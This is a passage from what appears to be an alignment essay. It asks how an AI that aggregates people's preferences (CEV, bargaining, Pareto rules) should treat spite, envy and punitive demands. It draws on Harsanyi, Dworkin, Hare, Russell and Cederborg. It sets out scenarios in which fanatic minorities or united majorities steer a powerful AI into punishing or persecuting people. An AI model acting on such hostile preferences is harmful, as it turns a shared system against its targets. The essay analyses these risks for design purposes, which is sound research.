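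Ng discusses concern for others, but the same step applies to hostility if $a$ is negative. When an AI adds up preferences instead of welfare, Ada's welfare gets a weight of 1 for her own sake, plus whatever weight each other person puts on it. If three friends each give it a weight of 0.1, its total weight is 1.3. If instead 100 people who dislike her each give it a weight of $-0.02$, the total is $1 - 100 \times 0.02 = -1$. The AI would then treat each unit of harm to Ada as a gain of one unit, even though each person dislikes her only mildly. Counting welfare alone keeps her weight at 1, however popular or unpopular she is.

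If the AI gives everyone's preferences equal weight, it can't also give everyone's welfare equal weight, unless people's feelings about one another happen to cancel out. Dworkin and Hart disagree about which kind of equality matters more, and the arithmetic doesn't settle that. But giving preferences equal weight, as Hart favours, would allow an unpopular person's suffering to count in favour of a policy, which is a serious drawback of treating Carol's dislike with respect.

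Ng excludes less than Harsanyi does. If Ben enjoys Ada's pain, his enjoyment is part of his own welfare, and Ng counts it. Ng considers a rule that would permit rape and rejects it because the victims and those who live in fear would lose more than the rapists would gain, so he still counts the rapists' gain. If Ben takes no pleasure in Ada's pain but thinks that justice requires it, Ng would ignore his wish. Most people would probably think Ben's claim is weaker when he enjoys her pain than when he thinks justice requires it.

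Dworkin also objected to counting preferences that come from a political theory, such as a Nazi's preference that Jews get less of what they want because they are Jewish. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so Dworkin thinks they contradict themselves if they help satisfy a preference that denies this. Chang finds no strict contradiction, since a utilitarian can believe that a theory is false and still count the wishes of people who hold it. But the position is awkward, because it has the utilitarian harm some people on the grounds that a view he considers baseless is popular.

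The argument also covers the wrong preferences. It would exclude preferences based on any rival theory, including egalitarian theories that most people find far more attractive than Nazism. But it wouldn't exclude Carol's, because she just dislikes Ada and has no theory about it.

### Filters or rights

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering Preferences*, asks whether exclusion is necessary when rights could protect people instead. He accepts that some preferences are too perverse to deserve respect, and that a utilitarian who looks only at amounts of utility can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. But he thinks it is premature to abandon utility for rights. This problem arises because utilitarians treat a preference as a bare ranking of outcomes and ignore the reasons for it. Sen called information about such reasons "non-utility information", but according to Chang,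 Goodin replies that the reasons why people want things are still information about their utilities.

Goodin proposes an "input filter" that excludes certain classes of preference when individual utilities are added up. He tries to justify it by appealing to the decision procedure itself. If a society combines people's preferences because every person matters, it has a reason not to count preferences that some people should matter less. This is close to Dworkin's argument and faces the same objection from Carol, who can say that she matters too.

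Filters and rights protect Ada against different things. A right not to lose her home would hold whatever Ben's motive was. A filter would stop his malice from counting but leave her exposed to his other interests, so he could still ask the AI to demolish her village to improve his view slightly. Unlike a right, a filter can also stop hostility from influencing the many choices where nobody's rights are at stake, such as whether the AI works on Ada's project or on one that she cares less about.

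### Whether a sadist's pleasure has any value

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that utilitarians should count every pleasure. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who is delighted because he wrongly believes that others exist and are in terrible pain. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary suffering, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

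Smart admits that the case is repugnant, but he thinks he can explain why. If, as children, we had got an electric shock whenever we tasted cheese, we would find cheese disgusting, though nothing is wrong with it. Sadists nearly always do harm, so we have learned to dislike sadism itself and not just its results. He adds that he isn't much inclined to argue with anyone who disagrees, because in every real case the harm is reason enough to oppose sadism.

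Several philosophers have denied that evil pleasure benefits even the person who feels it. Law (2008) rejects their arguments in *Evil Pleasure Is Good for You!*, although he finds the result unwelcome. Geoffrey Scarre, for instance, argues that well-being requires self-respect, and that self-respect requires a respect for others that is incompatible with sadistic enjoyment. Law replies that a racist may get plenty of self-respect from being honest in business and good to his family. He might be better off with wider sympathy, but that doesn't show that he gains nothing from the pleasures he has.

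Law imagines three people near a public torture session. A decent person sees it and feels sick, a sadist sees it and enjoys it, and another sadist, just as hardened, walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the decent person has the best life, but he thinks the sadist who enjoyed the torture is better off than the one who missed it.

If Law is right, Ben gains something when the AI hurts Ada, but whether the AI should count that gain is a separate question. Chang quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who says that excluding an antisocial preference means denying that its fulfilment has a claim on everyone else, not telling people what is good for them. Harsanyi can therefore accept everything Law says about sadists and still refuse to help them.

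Smart's example is a better objection to a filter that ignores sadistic pleasure in all circumstances than to Harsanyi's exclusion. Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences because nobody has to help Ben hurt a third person, and in the deluded sadist's case there is no third person. If an AI could satisfy Ben with a convincing fiction of suffering that hurts nobody, goodwill towards him would be a reason to provide it. But the fiction would satisfy him only if he wanted the experience. If he wants Ada to actually suffer, his delegate would know that the victim was imaginary and would keep asking for Ada's suffering.

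### How many persecutors it would take

In another essay in the Sen and Williams collection, the philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting hostile preferences. He derived utilitarianism from giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests, and he accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong.

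Hare gave three reasons why the sadist would also lose in practice: the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even a cure, and letting them have their way has enormous side effects. We recoil from imaginary cases in which these reasons fail, but he did not consider our reaction good evidence. He distinguished the simple principles people learn for everyday use from the slower thinking that someone with full knowledge of a case could do. Everyday principles suit the situations people actually meet, and he saw no reason to trust them in fantastic ones.

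Ng, also a utilitarian, rejects that kind of defence. He holds that ultimate moral principles must apply in every conceivable situation, however unlikely, so nobody can dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical.

Harsanyi replied to Hare in *Problems with Act-Utilitarianism and with Malevolent Preferences* (1988). He argued that however mild each persecutor's satisfaction is, the total will outweigh the victims' suffering if the ratio of persecutors to victims is large enough, so the problem arises even if nobody has fantastic desires. If a victim loses a million units and each persecutor gains one, it takes just over a million persecutors. At that rate, the satisfaction of eight billion people would outweigh the suffering of almost 8,000 victims.

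Giving hostile satisfaction a reduced weight would only raise the number of persecutors needed to outweigh the harm to each victim. At 1% of the normal weight, that number would be just over 100 million, which is still less than the world's population. Chang concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude such satisfaction completely.

Hare answered that in every actual case it is better to push institutions towards abandoning harmful pleasures, in the hope that people will soon change. Chang objects that this makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether the majority's hatred can change. If someone proved that the hatred would never change, most people would still oppose the genocide.

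Chang also gives realistic cases. A government may be undecided about immigration limits, or about a law that discriminates against gay people, with ordinary costs and benefits on each side. If it counts the satisfaction such measures would give people who simply dislike foreigners or gay people, that satisfaction could decide the matter.

Some of Hare's practical reasons would be weaker for a powerful AI. Many of cruelty's side effects arise because other people find out and become afraid, and an AI might be able to hide what it did. On the other hand, it should be better than any human institution at finding substitute pleasures. Hare's defence also depends on adding up utilities, which means hostile people need large numbers or extreme feelings to win. With a random-dictator fallback, as Cederborg and Yudkowsky showed, a small minority may be enough. The rarity of extreme hatred, Hare's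 main reassurance, then offers much less protection.

### When everyone prefers the harm

Ignoring part of what people want can leave all of them worse off by their own standards. Sen gave an example in 1970 with a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read the book and the lewd man would like to, so if only their preferences about their own reading count, the lewd man should have it. But the prude can't bear the thought of the lewd man enjoying it, and the lewd man would love to imagine the prude's shock. Each cares more about whether the other reads the book than about whether he reads it himself. Both would therefore prefer the prude to read it, but a rule that ignores their feelings about each other gives it to the lewd man.

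Spite can produce the same result. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a garden worth 10 to its owner, and each has a spite weight of 2. With both gardens intact, each has a utility of $10 - 2 \times 10 = -10$. With both destroyed, each has a utility of zero. Destroying both gardens is therefore a Pareto improvement if the AI counts their spite, whereas an AI that ignored it would keep them.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, argue that anyone who gives weight to something besides individual well-being will sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone. Their proof applies to Sen's first example, where Ben's well-being is 8 and Ada's is 6 under both redistribution and torture. A designer might rank redistribution higher because torture is wrong. If the torture option then gave both of them a tiny benefit, raising Ben to 8.01 and Ada to 6.01,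 that benefit could be too small to outweigh the designer's objection. The designer would still choose redistribution, although both Ada and Ben would be better off under torture.

Chang proposes treating fairness as a right that people can give up. He builds on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's proposal to let the prude and the lewd man trade their rights to decide what they read. In Chang's version, everyone is entitled to the outcome that is best when external preferences don't count. If everyone prefers another outcome when all their preferences count, they may exchange the fair outcome for it. Hostile preferences then count when everyone agrees, but they are never a reason to make anyone worse off than fairness requires. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner has suggested something similar for sadists, who would have to buy their victims' consent at whatever price the victims asked.

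Kaplow and Shavell think this reduces fairness to almost nothing, because a gain of a billionth of a cent for everyone would override any amount of unfairness. They also consider it odd that a change of two pennies for one person can decide whether fairness matters. Chang (2000) answers in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that tiny gains override fairness only when everyone, including the person treated unfairly, prefers to have them. If even one person loses a penny, that person is making a sacrifice for others, and it matters whether the others have a good reason to ask for it.

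Chang's rule would let Ada and Ben destroy their gardens, which seems acceptable if they both really want to. It would also choose the torture with the tiny benefit if redistribution were the only alternative. Sen avoids that result by denying that unanimous preference always decides the matter. A decision that affects billions of people will seldom require choosing between Chang's view and Sen's, because the victims of any serious harm will usually object, as will some people who hate to see it done.

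A victim's consent also means little if the alternative is worse. Cederborg's heretics agree to the lesser punishment because they fear a lottery in which fanatics might win everything. The lesser punishment is a Pareto improvement over that lottery, but not over Chang's fair outcome, because no heretic would trade that outcome for the punishment. His solution therefore protects people in a negotiation only if the fallback is free of hostile preferences.

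### Envy as a complaint of injustice

Harsanyi includes envy and resentment, along with sadism, among the preferences that should get no weight. That is hard to accept if Ben minds Ada having more because she got it unfairly.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes envy from resentment. He defines envy as hostility to other people's being better off, even when their advantage takes nothing from us, that is strong enough that we would give something up to deprive them of it. Resentment is a moral feeling, and people who feel it must be able to say what is unjust about an institution or wrong with someone's conduct. Ben resents Ada if he can explain how she rigged the division, but he envies her if his only complaint is that she has more.

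Rawls also thinks that envy is sometimes excusable, because an inequality can be so large, and damage people's self-respect so much, that nobody could reasonably ask them to overcome their envy. He therefore deals with envy in two steps. The people who choose the principles of justice in his thought experiment are free of envy, so that it can't distort their choice. Once they have chosen, he asks whether a society with those principles would arouse so much excusable envy that they should reconsider.

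In the Sen and Williams collection, Hare gives two reasons why a utilitarian should want a fairly equal society. One is that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The other is that inequality breeds "envy, hatred and malice", which make people miserable. A utilitarian who gave envy no weight would lose the second reason.

The earlier plan would bring Ada from 50 to 150 and Ben from 50 to 60, and nothing she gives up can go to him. If the AI ignores Ben's envy, it carries out the plan, and he is 10 better off. That seems right if Ada's project just happens to be the sort an AI can help with, but less so if the designers built the AI for projects like hers and never asked him. His utility function may look the same in both cases, so a filter that considers only the function would treat his complaint as envy even in the second case. This mistake could be common, because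 people in ultimatum experiments were much more likely to refuse an 8–2 split when the proposer could have divided the money evenly.

Dworkin's distinction doesn't help Ben here, because a preference about how much Ada should have is external whether it comes from envy or from a theory of justice.

Perhaps a complaint of injustice shouldn't count as a preference at all. If Ben says the division was rigged, his claim depends on whether he is right, not on how upset he is. A calm victim of fraud deserves as much as a furious one. The designers would then address the complaint when they chose the fallback and the rules for dividing benefits, so they could leave it out of Ben's utility function without ignoring it. But this demands much more of the designers, who would have to judge who is right about fairness rather than only record what everybody wants.

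### Punishment and the missing criterion

Demands for punishment need similar sorting. Suppose Ada stole Ben's boat. Ben may want the boat back, which is a personal preference about his own property. He may want her locked up so that she can't steal his next one, which is also about what happens to him. He may also want her to suffer because thieves deserve it. Only this last wish is external under Dworkin's rule, so most of what people want from a justice system would still count.

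Harsanyi's rule is harder to apply to a retributivist. Someone who demands that a murderer suffer may deny feeling ill will and say that letting the crime pass would insult the victim. Goodwill towards the victim seems to support the demand, while goodwill towards the murderer opposes it. Harsanyi says he excludes "clearly antisocial" preferences, and this one isn't clearly antisocial. But many people who would create a hell probably take no special pleasure in cruelty, so a filter that let through every demand for deserved suffering would miss much of the danger.

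Harsanyi knew that his account was incomplete. In a footnote to his essay in the Sen and Williams collection, he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we have to respect only people's legitimate interests. Excluding antisocial preferences would be a special case of this principle. But neither Nelson nor Harsanyi gives a clear formal test of legitimacy. Harsanyi says that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarian philosophy, and leaves it for another occasion.

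According to Chang, Harsanyi adopted Dworkin's rule in 1988 and endorsed excluding all external preferences, meaning preferences about other people. This test is much clearer, since it is usually easier to tell whom a preference is about than whether it is malicious. But it also excludes many preferences that nobody would call antisocial.

### What happens to altruism

Ben's love for his daughter is as external as his hatred of Ada. Dworkin accepts this because affection can be partial. If Carol is fond of Ben and would get 3 units of pleasure from seeing him get the hospital bed, Ada loses it just as she did when Carol disliked her. When there isn't enough for everyone, affection can do the same damage as contempt. A white official who wishes black people well but cares a little more about other whites could produce much the same admissions list as one who despises black people.

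But affection and contempt have different effects when one person can benefit without another losing out. If there are two beds, Carol's fondness for Ben gives nobody a reason to keep Ada out, while her dislike of Ada still does. Harsanyi's original view fits this difference better than Dworkin's, because goodwill towards Carol can give people a reason to help Ben for her sake but can't oblige anyone to hurt Ada.

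Giving altruistic preferences no weight also has some strange results. Dworkin would disregard even an ascetic's wish to live on less so that others can have more, because it depends on an external preference. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more and to make environmentalists spend less time recycling. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of an opera singer who performs because she enjoys pleasing an audience, not for the fee. The rule implies that she shouldn't sing, because her enjoyment doesn't count.

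Under Chang's amendment, moral and altruistic views count when they shape how people want to live their own lives, but not when they are demands about how others should live. The ascetic may live simply, and a person who finds pornography degrading may ask not to see it in the street, but may not ask that nobody look at it at home. For a shared AI, this would let Ben ask for a neighbourhood without Ada in it, but he could not ask that she live nowhere at all.

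The double-counting argument works only if the people someone cares about are already in the calculation, and this limit matters more here than it did for the law. Ng can leave out his concern for others because he has counted everyone else's welfare in full. In a negotiation with one delegate for each living person, animals and people not yet born have no delegates, so somebody's concern for them may be the only way their interests count. If the designers removed every external preference, the small group in Arbital's example that strongly opposes cruelty to animals would have nothing left to bargain for.

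The objection would lose its force if the designers gave animals and future people their own delegates. If they don't, they have good reason to exclude hostile preferences and keep those that express concern for others, even though this brings back some of the favouritism that worried Dworkin.

### Russell's application to AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up Harsanyi's idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposes that machines should learn what people prefer and then act on it. In a passage on nice, nasty and envious humans, he treats each person's utility as their own well-being plus other people's well-being, multiplied by a factor for how much they care. For Ben and Ada,

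$$U_B = w_B + c\,w_A$$

Ben is nice if $c$ is positive and nasty if it is negative. A negative $c$ is the spite weight used here with its sign reversed. Russell quotes Harsanyi's argument about goodwill and cautiously suggests that this may be one place where designers can deliberately favor some preferences over others. In the formula, that means replacing a negative $c$ with zero and keeping a positive one, which is closer to Harsanyi's earlier position than to Dworkin's.

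Russell thinks that envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, and who was cheerful because his neighbour had lost even more. Let $E$ be the strength of Ben's envy and $P$ the strength of his pride in being ahead. If both depend on the difference between his well-being and Ada's, then

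$$U_B = w_B - E(w_A - w_B) + P(w_B - w_A) = (1 + E + P)w_B - (E + P)w_A$$

Ada's well-being now has a negative weight, as it would if Ben were a sadist. With $E$ and $P$ both at 0.25, he behaves the same as someone with a spite weight of one third.

The equivalence holds only if both feelings operate whether Ben is ahead or behind. Under the definition used here, Ben with an envy weight of 0.5 acts as if he had a spite weight of one third while Ada has more than he does, and is indifferent to her once she doesn't. A machine that treated his envy as sadism would be right about what he wants while Ada is ahead, but would wrongly expect him to keep wanting her to have less after he caught up.

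If the machine learned $c$ from behaviour, it could also mistake anger for spite. When Ben turned down 2 units out of 10 because Ada had tried to cheat him, it would record a negative $c$, set it to zero and infer that he should be content with 2. The filter would then remove his objection to being cheated as if it were spite.

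## Filters, vetoes and other changes to the negotiation

Suppose the designers do as Russell suggests and set Ben's spite weight to zero before he and Ada bargain over the 100 units. If his weight was 0.5, this filter reduces his share under the Nash solution from 66.7 units to 50, and Ada gets the other 50. The filter also ends the deadlock between two very spiteful people. At weights of 0.5 and 3, no division satisfies both Ada and Ben, but an AI that ignores both weights splits the units evenly.

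The filter changes the calculation but not Ben's preferences. He still minds Ada having 50 units, so the even split is worth $50 - 25 = 25$ to him, half of what he would have had without the filter. If his weight were 2, the split would be worth −50 to him, and he would rather the AI stayed off. The filter can therefore impose a deal that a very spiteful person would reject, although much of CEV's appeal was that people who disagree could all accept it.

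### Filtering the fallback as well

A filter that covers only the deal leaves Ben's threats in place. In the earlier example he could sabotage Ada's work if the talks failed, which would put her at −60 and him at −20. Her loss pleased him enough to make this fallback worth +10 to him, and he got all 100 units. His share under the Nash solution depends on how much of the calculation the filter covers:

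| Where the AI ignores Ben's spite | Ben's share |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100 |
| In how he values a deal | 85 |
| In how he values a deal and the fallback | 70 |
| Also in predicting what he would do if the talks failed | 50 |

At 85 units, the AI disregards Ben's resentment of Ada's share but still counts his pleasure in wrecking her work. At 70, it disregards the pleasure but still expects the sabotage, which would hurt her more than him. The threat disappears only when the AI considers what Ben would do without his spite, because he would then have no reason to give up 20 units.

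The real Ben could still carry out the sabotage. At a weight of 0.5 he has no reason to, since the even split is worth 25 to him and the sabotage only 10. Above a weight of about 0.64 he would prefer the sabotage, so the designers would need another way to stop him.

A random-dictator fallback also needs to be filtered. In Yudkowsky's example, a fanatical 1% made the fallback worth −0.01 to everyone else. Ignoring the fanatics' hatred when they vote on a deal doesn't change that value if a fanatic who won the imagined lottery could still use the AI to hurt people, so the others would still make concessions to avoid the fallback. If the filter also applies to what a winner may do, a fanatic could at worst take everything for some harmless purpose. The fallback is then worth 0.99 to the others, and the most they would concede drops from everything to 1%.

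Filtering out spite works only for people whose aims are harmless once the AI removes their hostility. Some of Yudkowsky's spoilants have no ill will toward anyone but want something that happens to be terrible for everyone else. The filter would leave them with all their bargaining power.

### Hostility in the form of a principle

In a 2025 exchange in the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one commenter proposed a filter of this kind for CEV. It would remove from each delegate any preference for inverting another person's utility function. People could still want their neighbour Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but they couldn't want him to suffer. The commenter anticipated the objection that a man might like watching heretics burn only for how it looks, and replied that the AI could show him convincing images.

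Cederborg agrees that a taste for certain sights is no problem, but describes other people the filter would miss. One is the man who thinks an AI is unethical if it fails to punish heretics. His preference is about the AI's conduct, and lying to him wouldn't satisfy it, because he wants the AI to actually be ethical. Another, called George, thinks it would be nice if every heretic were put in the situation George would most regret being in. His wish doesn't mention suffering, or anyone's preferences but his own.

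Cederborg adds that George needn't feel strongly. If he would vote for this outcome when all else is equal, the others have a reason to offer him something for his vote. But someone who cares only a little should be willing to trade his vote for a modest share of the AI's effort. The man with the principle is more dangerous, because he may refuse every offer.

The filter could select wishes by what they would do to people, regardless of motive. It would then discard any wish for someone to be treated in a way she would refuse, including the wishes of both George and the man of principle. Cederborg's own proposal comes close to this.

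### A veto over wishes about oneself

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests changing which preferences the AI adopts. For example, a preference about Ada would count only if it expresses concern for her well-being, or if she would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone else would have the same protection.

Ben's spite fails both tests, so he and Ada split the 100 units evenly. The rule also covers the fallback, because it governs what the AI will consider at all. The heretics' delegates would know that even a fanatic who won the lottery couldn't have them punished, so they would have no reason to vote for the lesser punishment. A majority of 51% that wanted to hurt the other 49% couldn't do so either.

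Much depends on who decides what counts as concern. Cederborg doesn't specify this, but observes that essentially any common-sense reading removes the threat of the maximum punishment. If the person with the wish decides, an inquisitor can say that he tortures heretics to save their souls. Extrapolation would help in his case because he relies on a factual claim about the afterlife. It would help less with parents who know all the facts about their daughter's contented life in a virtual world and sincerely think she is wasting it.

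If Ada decides which wishes show concern for her, the test for concern adds nothing, because she can already approve any wish she likes. Otherwise the designers must decide, and they would need a theory of well-being. Under most theories, billions of people could sincerely want to improve Ada in ways she would hate, and the rule would count all their wishes. Dropping the test might be better. It would exclude few well-meaning wishes, because Ada would usually approve of them, and it would protect her from kindness she doesn't want.

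The designers also have to decide which preferences are about Ada. If she rigged the division, Ben's complaint that she has too much is a preference about her, and she won't approve of it. He would have to claim a larger share for himself instead. Similarly, a murderer would veto other people's wish to see him suffer, but he couldn't veto his neighbours' wish to stay alive, so the AI would still have a reason to restrain him.

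The hardest cases involve people who have no veto, because the rule protects only the individuals whose preferences the AI is built to consider. For example, if someone wanted to create artificial minds and mistreat them, the victims couldn't veto the plan because they wouldn't exist yet.

Cederborg argues that an AI with this kind of individual protection can't also be one that does what humanity as a whole wants. Suppose everybody except Dave wants him to stop being the sort of person who likes cracking his knuckles. They all feel equally strongly, nobody cares about autonomy or rights as such, and the AI can alter him without side effects. An AI that follows the group would alter Dave, while one that gives him a real say over preferences about himself would leave him alone.

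This shows that the two aims conflict, though perhaps rarely in ways that matter. Cederborg thinks nothing is lost by giving up on the group's will, because billions of people have no shared will until somebody chooses a rule for combining theirs. An AI that does what a group wants can be as bad for the group's members as an AI that does what a person wants can be for that person's cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind and discard his body, doing what he wants will kill every one of his cells, and nobody would conclude that the AI had misunderstood him.

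Cederborg goes further and calls such a say necessary for safety, because without it people have no reason to expect the AI to want to help them more than hurt them. That seems too strong. Most people in the money-destruction experiments left a stranger's money alone when they had nothing to resent, so Ada could reasonably expect most of humanity to wish her no harm. The argument is much stronger when the procedure gives extra power to the few who wish her harm, as the random-dictator fallback does, or when Ada belongs to a group that most people despise.

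### Leaving out those who would ignore everyone else

Yudkowsky also worried that the majority could be dangerous without being spiteful. In what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of people would, even after idealisation, accept a world in which they had rights but could own artificial people as slaves. They would enjoy being god-emperors so much that the other 10% couldn't outbid them in the parliament. A filter for spite would let them through because they need not be hostile, and the slaves would have no delegates.

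The people who built the AI could check the result and overrule it, but that would tempt them to take over. They might also be wrong. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the future it proposes and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky's solution gives the check to the contributors' extrapolated volitions and limits them to yes or no:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would choose.
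2. It extrapolates the volitions of those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and asks whether they could accept the result.
3. If they say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any decision process that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it held unchecked power. This version is called the fallback CEV.
4. The contributors vote on the fallback CEV in the same way.
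5. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The AI also removes strategic thinking from the votes. Nobody's extrapolation may adjust its wishes to pass the check, and the contributors may not reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one. They have to judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow.

Yudkowsky defends the exclusion as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI represent her even though she would ignore everyone else if she had the power. If acting alone without regard for others is acceptable, she can't object when the contributors do it to her, and if it isn't, she can't defend her own values.

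Harsanyi would remove much less, because he would ignore only Ben's hostile wishes and count the rest. Yudkowsky's wording allows dropping only part of someone's extrapolation, but if a part fails the test, the harmless wishes in it are dropped too. The test excludes indifference as well as hostility, which is why it works against slave owners.

In the 100-unit example, the filter would exclude too many people. Ada cares only about her own share, so with unchecked power she would presumably ignore Ben. The fallback CEV would exclude them both, leaving nobody to bargain. Real people are rarely so single-minded, and those who remained would by definition care about others, so they would probably look after the people the AI had excluded. But this would be generosity on their part, and Ben would have lost his say.

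This procedure would probably have prevented the disaster with the two punishments. The fanatics would consider most contributors heretics, so those contributors' extrapolated volitions would reject the lesser punishment, and the fallback CEV would leave the fanatics out. But the contributors may also disagree with one another, and Arbital doesn't specify how to combine their votes. If they used a parliament with a random-dictator fallback, a fanatic among them could extract approval. If one person in a thousand is a fanatic, a project with 1,000 contributors has a 63% chance of including at least one.

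The check also does not protect people whose suffering the contributors would tolerate. Anyone outside the project has to trust that its members, at their best, would find the same things horrible.

### Allowing only improvements for everyone

Davidad's plan, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, keeps the random dictator but lets the winner choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. A fanatic can't choose the maximum punishment, because it would make the heretics worse off, so the worst he can do is keep all the benefits for himself. If fanatics are 1% of the population, the fallback is worth 0.99 to everyone else, the same as with a complete filter.

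The rule also stops a majority from making a minority worse off than they would have been without the AI. But it gives every person a veto, as Nash bargaining does when the fallback is that the AI stays off, and spiteful people can use the veto to get more. The commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives an example in which a button can produce twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. The fanatic counts each cake he gets as a gain and each cake a heretic gets as an equal loss. An even split of two cakes each would leave him 16 worse off, so he vetoes it. Giving him eleven and each heretic one makes everyone better off. Nobody gets tortured, though the commenter admits that this split isn't especially fair.

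Adding more fanatics makes things worse. If there were two, and each resented everyone else including the other, each would need at least as many cakes as the rest of the group combined. They would have to take ten each and leave none for the other eight people. With three such fanatics, no division would pass. More generally, if some people have a spite weight of $s$ towards every other person, each of them needs at least a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the total, so a deal is possible only if their number is no greater than

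$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

At a weight of 0.5 the limit is three people, and at 0.01 it is 101. A population of eight billion would surely include more than that. The calculation assumes that resentment adds up, so that a spiteful man minds a million strangers prospering a million times as much as he minds one. If he minds only how well other people do on average, an even split is acceptable to everyone whose weight is no more than 1. Minding the average seems closer to ordinary resentment, and it would leave plenty of Pareto improvements.

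### One person who cannot be bought

Cederborg thinks no AI would leave everyone at least as well off as having no AI, even if almost everyone could be compensated. A single person committed to punishing heretics is enough to prevent it. This person believes that an AI that spares heretics is unethical, and that letting an unethical AI decide the world's fate is worse than having no AI. At least one heretic will refuse to be punished, so whatever the AI does, either the heretic or the punisher will be worse off than without it.

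The commenter put the chance that such people would rule out every Pareto improvement at 20%. Extrapolation might change the punisher's mind, and even if it didn't, there might be a way around his principle. The parliament could build an AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to, or many AIs with only human ability, none of which would decide the world's fate. The commenter thought it 50% likely that something like this would work, and 80% likely that delegates who had reflected for an eternity would find some solution.

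Cederborg answers that, to the punisher, deliberately building an AI that can't punish is morally the same as refusing to punish. No one would be looking for a clever solution at this stage either, because the rule determines which options the delegates receive. An AI that applied the rule honestly would only confirm that the list of options was empty. If the delegates could invent options, the fanatics' delegates could too.

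The commenter then suggested that the AI compare each option with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, rather than with a world without superintelligence. The punisher could then no longer object to the AI's existence, since it exists either way. Cederborg replies with a second punisher, who differs from the first only in thinking that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. For him, the world gets worse as soon as the AI acts without punishing heretics.

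Lowering the baseline doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the comparison is with a world where everyone feels as if they are on fire. Two fanatics with different religions, who each think it wrong to relieve a heretic's pain, could still block every improvement if everyone was a heretic to at least one of them. Cederborg accepts that such people would be extremely rare, but two would be enough.

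Economists talk about Pareto improvements without running into this problem. When an economist says that a tax reform would make everyone better off, nobody objects that it would also benefit people who deserve to burn in hell. Cederborg points out that economists take for granted that economic policy doesn't have to satisfy wishes for other people to suffer. Ordinary uses of the Pareto idea therefore already include an unwritten filter.

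If the list of improvements is empty, the AI does nothing. This wastes a powerful AI, but it is much better than the lesser punishment. Cederborg worries that designers would loosen the rule until something passed. The people with the most influence would then be fanatics who could only just be persuaded to agree, and in return they would demand a say in how others have to live.

### Measuring improvement by filtered preferences

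The commenter's last suggestion is to make the hidden filter explicit. When checking whether an option is a Pareto improvement, the AI would ignore any wish for another person to do badly. Nobody could reject an option because it made Dave happier, but they could still reject it because they hated the sound of him cracking his knuckles.

This solves the cake problem completely, because without his resentment the fanatic gains two cakes from an even split, like everyone else. It also deals with the two fanatics who object to relieving pain. It misses the punisher if the filter screens for ill will and detects only a principle about ethical AIs. A filter based on effects would catch him, because his principle requires treatment that someone else would refuse.

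Cederborg's example of Intef and Ahmose is harder to answer, because neither man's demand is about what happens to other people. Ancient Egyptians took the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, which later fell down. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple has a duty to do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. They need the same stones. Each thinks an AI that could rebuild his temple but didn't would be unethical, and would rather have no AI than an unethical one.

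Cederborg shows that the vetoes may remain even if the AI ignores all preferences about itself. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, somebody would later launch a badly designed AI that killed everyone and destroyed the stones. Both men would regard that as an accident, like an earthquake. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than have an AI choose not to restore the right temple when it could. So each still vetoes whatever the other would accept.

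Filtering therefore answers only the part of Cederborg's argument that concerns hostility. Giving billions of people a veto they can use for any reason would be a problem even if nobody were spiteful.

The designers could avoid this problem by giving people a veto only over harm to their own well-being. If the temple upset Intef, the AI could make up for his distress with other things he enjoys, even if he didn't think the exchange was fair. Davidad's plan already moves in this direction by asking for something "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement, judged both by people's own standards and by a "depersonalized" measure of well-being. That wording keeps one stubborn objector from stopping everything, but someone would still have to decide how close is close enough.

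Judging by well-being alone would also ignore objections to animal cruelty from people whose own lives it doesn't affect. And it would protect existing advantages, good and bad. A tyrant who enjoyed his power could keep it unless the AI offered him something he enjoyed as much.

### Dropping the lottery or adding up utilities

Dropping the imagined lottery would take away the fanatics' leverage, but it would also free Cederborg's united 51% to hurt the other 49%.

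More sophisticated voting rules don't prevent this. Many of them satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires that an option win if it would beat every other in a two-way vote. A majority that agrees about everything wins all such votes, so its favorite option must win. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows that such a majority also prevails under a version by Scott Garrabrant in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, because the winning lottery always gives the majority what it wants.

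In ordinary politics, courts or the risk of civil war would deter a majority that only mildly wanted to persecute 49% of the population. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without any such risk. Cederborg also suggests that united majorities might be more common among extrapolated delegates than among voters, especially if many people value agreeing with the majority for its own sake.

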